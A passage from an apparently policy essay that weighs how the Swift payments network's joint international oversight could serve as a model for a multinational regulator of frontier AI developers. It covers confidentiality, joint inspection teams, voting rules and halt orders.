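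A joint AI regulator could repeat this mistake. If OpenAI had told it in confidence about the Medicare breach, its members might have decided that an intrusion into a health portal was a matter for Australia's cybersecurity agency, and that secrecy rules prevented them from telling anyone there. The regulator's founding treaty would need to require it to warn the affected country.

### What would carry over to AI

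Under Swift's arrangement, the host country leads oversight and foreign inspectors share access. This could suit AI because there are so few frontier developers. The United States could lead the oversight of OpenAI and Anthropic, using its own law to gain access to their laboratories, while officials from other countries joined the inspections. A permanent joint team for each developer would work better than having inspectors take turns, since a developer might replace its best model several times before the strictest inspector came back.

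Swift's inner and outer groups could also help with secrecy. A few inspectors with security clearance could test a model or examine how a developer protected its weights, while other member countries received only the conclusions. Those countries would still have to trust the inspectors, so the inner group should include at least one country without a frontier developer.

Swift has much better reasons to cooperate than an AI developer. Its owners are the institutions that would suffer if its network failed, and the central banks that oversee it have considerable power over many of those institutions. Belgium also has little interest in helping Swift beat a foreign rival. By contrast, OpenAI's investors profit if it releases models quickly, and the US government wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. If the members of an AI regulator decided by consensus, the United States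 could veto any criticism of its own firms. Majority voting would remove that veto, but it might also lead the United States to leave.

Consensus would probably also be too slow. Swift's oversight had its last major review before the new law in 2005, about twenty years earlier, whereas frontier AI developers release new models every few months. An AI regulator could let its lead country order an immediate halt, and let a majority of members do so if the lead country refused. The majority's power would be of little use unless American law required the developer to obey the order.

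The Federal Reserve already helps to oversee a Belgian company, but the United States has not offered foreign officials a similar role at OpenAI.
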